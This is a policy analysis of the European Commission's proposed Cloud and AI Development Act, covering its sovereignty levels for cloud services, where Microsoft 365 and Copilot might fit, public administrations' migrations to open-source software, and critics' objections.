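The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would rate cloud services by how well they resist foreign control. It starts from the finding that EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there, while three American companies hold over 70%. The criteria below for the first three levels come from the Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), and those for level 4 come from Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*.

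| Level | Vendor under foreign control | Other main requirements | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed, unless its home country makes it report unexploited software flaws to the government | EU-based company; infrastructure and data, including usage data, in the EU | Vendor's own declaration, which a national authority reviews |
| 2 | Allowed if the vendor prevents foreign access to data, foreign disruption and obedience to foreign sanctions | Staff and support in the EU; security certificate; full list of software components | Independent audit, reviewed every year |
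| 3 | Excluded, unless the Commission recognises the home country | Staff must be EU citizens | Independent audit, reviewed every year |
| 4 | Excluded | Higher security certificate; no foreign control over the development of any software component | Independent audit, reviewed every year |

Each level includes the requirements of those below it. At levels 1 to 3, a public buyer can waive the rule that data must stay in the EU. The criteria leave out hardware, so a service could run on American chips and still reach the top level.

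Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), a critique from a European think tank, puts the share of public-sector activities that would need only level 1 at about 70%. Mondaq reports that the Commission assumes about 1% of workloads would need level 4. If the two estimates count roughly the same thing, about 29% would fall under levels 2 and 3.

### Which buyers the Act would bind

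The duties would fall on EU institutions and public bodies. Governments would have to assess which public activities matter to public order, in fields such as defence, justice, health and energy, and assign each of them level 2, 3 or 4. All other public bodies would have to use services of at least level 1. If the assessment required a new provider, the authority would have at most 12 months to move. That would be very little time for a large organisation, since AFM and DNB expect a change of platform to take several years.

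In exceptional cases, an authority could depart from these rules if no adequate service exists, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. Microsoft's customers would probably rely on the first and third exceptions.

Private banks and energy companies would not have to buy services at any particular level. Article 31 lets them carry out the same kind of assessment voluntarily. In justified cases, however, the Commission could adopt a delegated act that makes such assessments compulsory for private companies in highly critical sectors and prescribes measures to reduce the risk. State-owned energy companies would not automatically be covered either, because the procurement rules leave out public undertakings in the utilities sector, as the Belgian law firm Eubelius notes in *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*.

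The rules may still affect private companies. The Commission expects regulated industries to copy public buyers' requirements, and a vendor that has built a level 2 service for ministries has good reason to offer it to banks.

### Where an American suite with an assistant would fit

The Act covers office suites that run online. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, lists office software among the applications that cloud providers supply.

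Microsoft 365 could probably reach level 1, because Microsoft has an Irish subsidiary and has committed to keeping European business customers' data in the region. Including Copilot makes this harder, because in early 2026 the commitment did not cover Copilot's Anthropic models or its web searches through Bing. Unless a public buyer accepted the data transfers, Microsoft would have to offer a Copilot whose models and searches all run in the EU.

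Whether an American-controlled vendor can meet level 2 depends on how an auditor interprets "prevented". On a strict reading, none can, because the US government can order the vendor to provide access. Carniaux's testimony would be the obvious evidence for this. On a looser reading, Microsoft would qualify if it could not produce readable data even when ordered to. Open Future believes that level 2 leaves room for "sovereign cloud" offers from American companies.

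An AI assistant makes the looser reading harder to satisfy. A customer can encrypt stored files with a key that Microsoft never sees, but an assistant has to read a file to summarise it. Copilot cannot use files protected with Microsoft's Double Key Encryption, which needs a key held by the customer. An agency could therefore protect its most sensitive files well with this encryption, but it could not use Copilot on them. Encryption also does not protect against an order to stop the service or disconnect a sanctioned user.

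The vendor would choose and pay its auditor. The authority in the vendor's main EU country would then make the first official decision on whether to recognise the service. For most large American suites, including Microsoft's, that country is Ireland. Other member states could object, and the Commission would settle disputes.

At level 3, Microsoft could qualify only if the Commission recognised the United States. Article 18 requires, among other things, that the country has no measures to compel a provider to disrupt a service or apply sanctions that EU or national law does not accept. Under current American sanctions law, recognition would be very hard to justify. Open Future objects that the Commission could still grant recognition later under political pressure, and wants a public consultation before it does. Level 4 has no such exception, because Article 18 covers only level 3.

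### Whether local operation changes the answer

Microsoft's cloud software could plausibly reach level 3 if a European company runs it, provided that Microsoft does not count as a subcontractor and its engineers do no support work. The level 3 criteria accept software licensed from a foreign company if the operator blocks remote features that could disrupt it. In France, Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, a company set up to run Microsoft's cloud software. SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud has the same purpose in Germany, and both companies are under European control. Level 4 would remain out of reach because Microsoft controls how the software develops.

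An American order could no longer shut down such a service overnight, but it could stop the software updates. The programs would keep running while unpatched security flaws accumulated, so the operator would have months rather than hours to find a replacement.

A public body can also run the software itself. Microsoft 365 Local, announced in June 2025, combines server versions of Microsoft's email and file-sharing programs for use in customers' own data centres. A body that buys licences and runs its own servers does not appear to be buying a cloud service, so the four levels might not apply. It would control its data and whether the software keeps running, but the announced package did not include Copilot. The body would need another assistant that runs locally, perhaps one built on a European model.

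Running servers locally also has risks. In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing program, and broke into hundreds of organisations that ran it on their own servers. The online version in Microsoft 365 was not affected.

### The state of negotiations

The Parliament briefing still listed the Act as legislation in progress on 18 November 2026. A week earlier, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported a push in Parliament to reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers.

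The Act would apply one year after it enters into force, and the first risk assessments would be due by then. If it entered into force in January 2028, an authority that had to change provider might have until January 2030. The Commission could also amend the criteria for each level by delegated act and would have to review them every 18 months, so a vendor that qualifies at first could fail later.

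### What a government can do alone

Governments do not have to wait for the Act. For military networks and state secrets, they can rely on their responsibility for national security under the EU treaties, but that argument is weaker for ordinary office work. American suppliers have rights under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which also protects their European subsidiaries from discrimination over foreign ownership. The agreement allows exceptions for security and public order, and the Commission relies on the public order exception to justify the higher levels of the Act.

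A public body can usually take an easier route than declaring a supplier a threat. It can decide that it needs open file formats, access to source code or software that runs on its own servers, and it can develop software itself. Schleswig-Holstein, for example, chose LibreOffice without having to make such a declaration about Microsoft.

France has gone further with its own security label, SecNumCloud, which limits non-European shareholders to 24% each and 39% together. A 2024 law requires state bodies to protect particularly sensitive data in the cloud against access by non-EU authorities. The draft Act could complicate these rules. Member states would carry out the risk assessments themselves, but Article 29 would let the Commission replace a level it considered inappropriate. Open Future fears that the levels would stop governments from setting stricter rules. A government could still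 invoke national security, and the Court of Justice would probably have to decide the limits of that argument.

### Administrations that have left Microsoft

By October 2025 Schleswig-Holstein had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes, with over 100 million emails and calendar entries, to open-source software. Two months later it reported that LibreOffice had replaced Microsoft Office on nearly 80% of its workplaces outside the tax administration. The state expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against a one-off investment of €9 million. At that rate the investment would pay for itself in about seven months, not counting employees' time. Judges and police officers complained about the new email system, and some specialist programs still needed Word or Excel.

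Austria's armed forces moved about 16,000 workplaces to LibreOffice in 2025. They said they wanted independence from foreign cloud services, not lower costs, and they paid programmers to add missing features. Denmark's digital ministry announced a similar move that summer for a much smaller staff. In January 2026 the French government decided to replace Teams and Zoom with its own program, Visio, by 2027, and estimated that this would save €1 million a year for every 100,000 users.

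Munich is usually cited as a warning about moving away from Microsoft software. The city moved about 15,000 computers to Linux and open-source office programs between 2004 and 2013, then voted in 2017 to return to Windows, at an estimated cost of about €50 million. Users had complained about compatibility, and the city's political leadership had changed. Both problems could recur elsewhere, because a migration takes longer than an election cycle and a single city can do little about the file formats everyone else uses.

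Administrations that leave Microsoft save mainly on licence fees, so avoiding Copilot subscriptions as well would increase the savings. But they also have to find another assistant, and few of these projects have tested one at scale. France began a trial for 10,000 civil servants in late 2025, using models from the French company Mistral.

### The critics and the replies

The most serious objection is that European services may be less secure. Microsoft, Google and Amazon can spend far more on security than a small vendor, and the SharePoint attack shows the risks for customers who run their own servers. But size does not guarantee security. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read American officials' email, and an American government review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. The Act addresses part of the objection by requiring a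 security certificate from level 2 upwards, but small vendors would still lack engineers.

Critics also call the Act protectionist. Peters (2026) makes this argument in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* on behalf of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google. The association has an obvious interest, but ownership rules do exclude some companies regardless of how they behave. The European Commission denies that technological sovereignty means "isolation, protectionism, or tech decoupling". Its better argument is that a vendor's good conduct cannot remove a risk that comes from the vendor's government. The United States used the same reasoning in 2024 when it banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software because of Moscow's power over the company.

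The protectionism charge is stronger against a separate rule in the Act. In tenders for innovative cloud and AI services, public buyers would have to award points for a bidder's contribution to European industry, and the preamble suggests up to 15 points out of 120. This rule would promote European companies whether or not a foreign government poses a risk.

Trade retaliation is a real possibility. In December 2025 the American trade representative named SAP, Spotify and Mistral among the European companies that could face restrictions if the EU kept up its measures against American technology firms. Retaliation would hurt exporters that have nothing to do with cloud services. Supporters can answer that such threats are a reason to reduce dependence, but this does not help an exporter that loses a contract in the meantime. The Commission proposes limiting levels 3 and 4 to a small part of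 government, which would provoke the United States less but also protect less of the public sector.

The shortage of alternatives is clearest in office software, where Microsoft and Google hold nearly the whole market. In 2025 the Dutch tax authority went ahead with a move to Microsoft 365 because it had found no suitable European replacement. Supporters expect public demand to create better products, as happened on a small scale when Austria paid for improvements to LibreOffice. But if most of the public sector needs only level 1, and Microsoft can meet it, vendors of alternatives may gain few new customers. Open Future therefore expects the Act to preserve the status quo, and recommends that public bodies buy from several vendors by default and give priority to open-source software.
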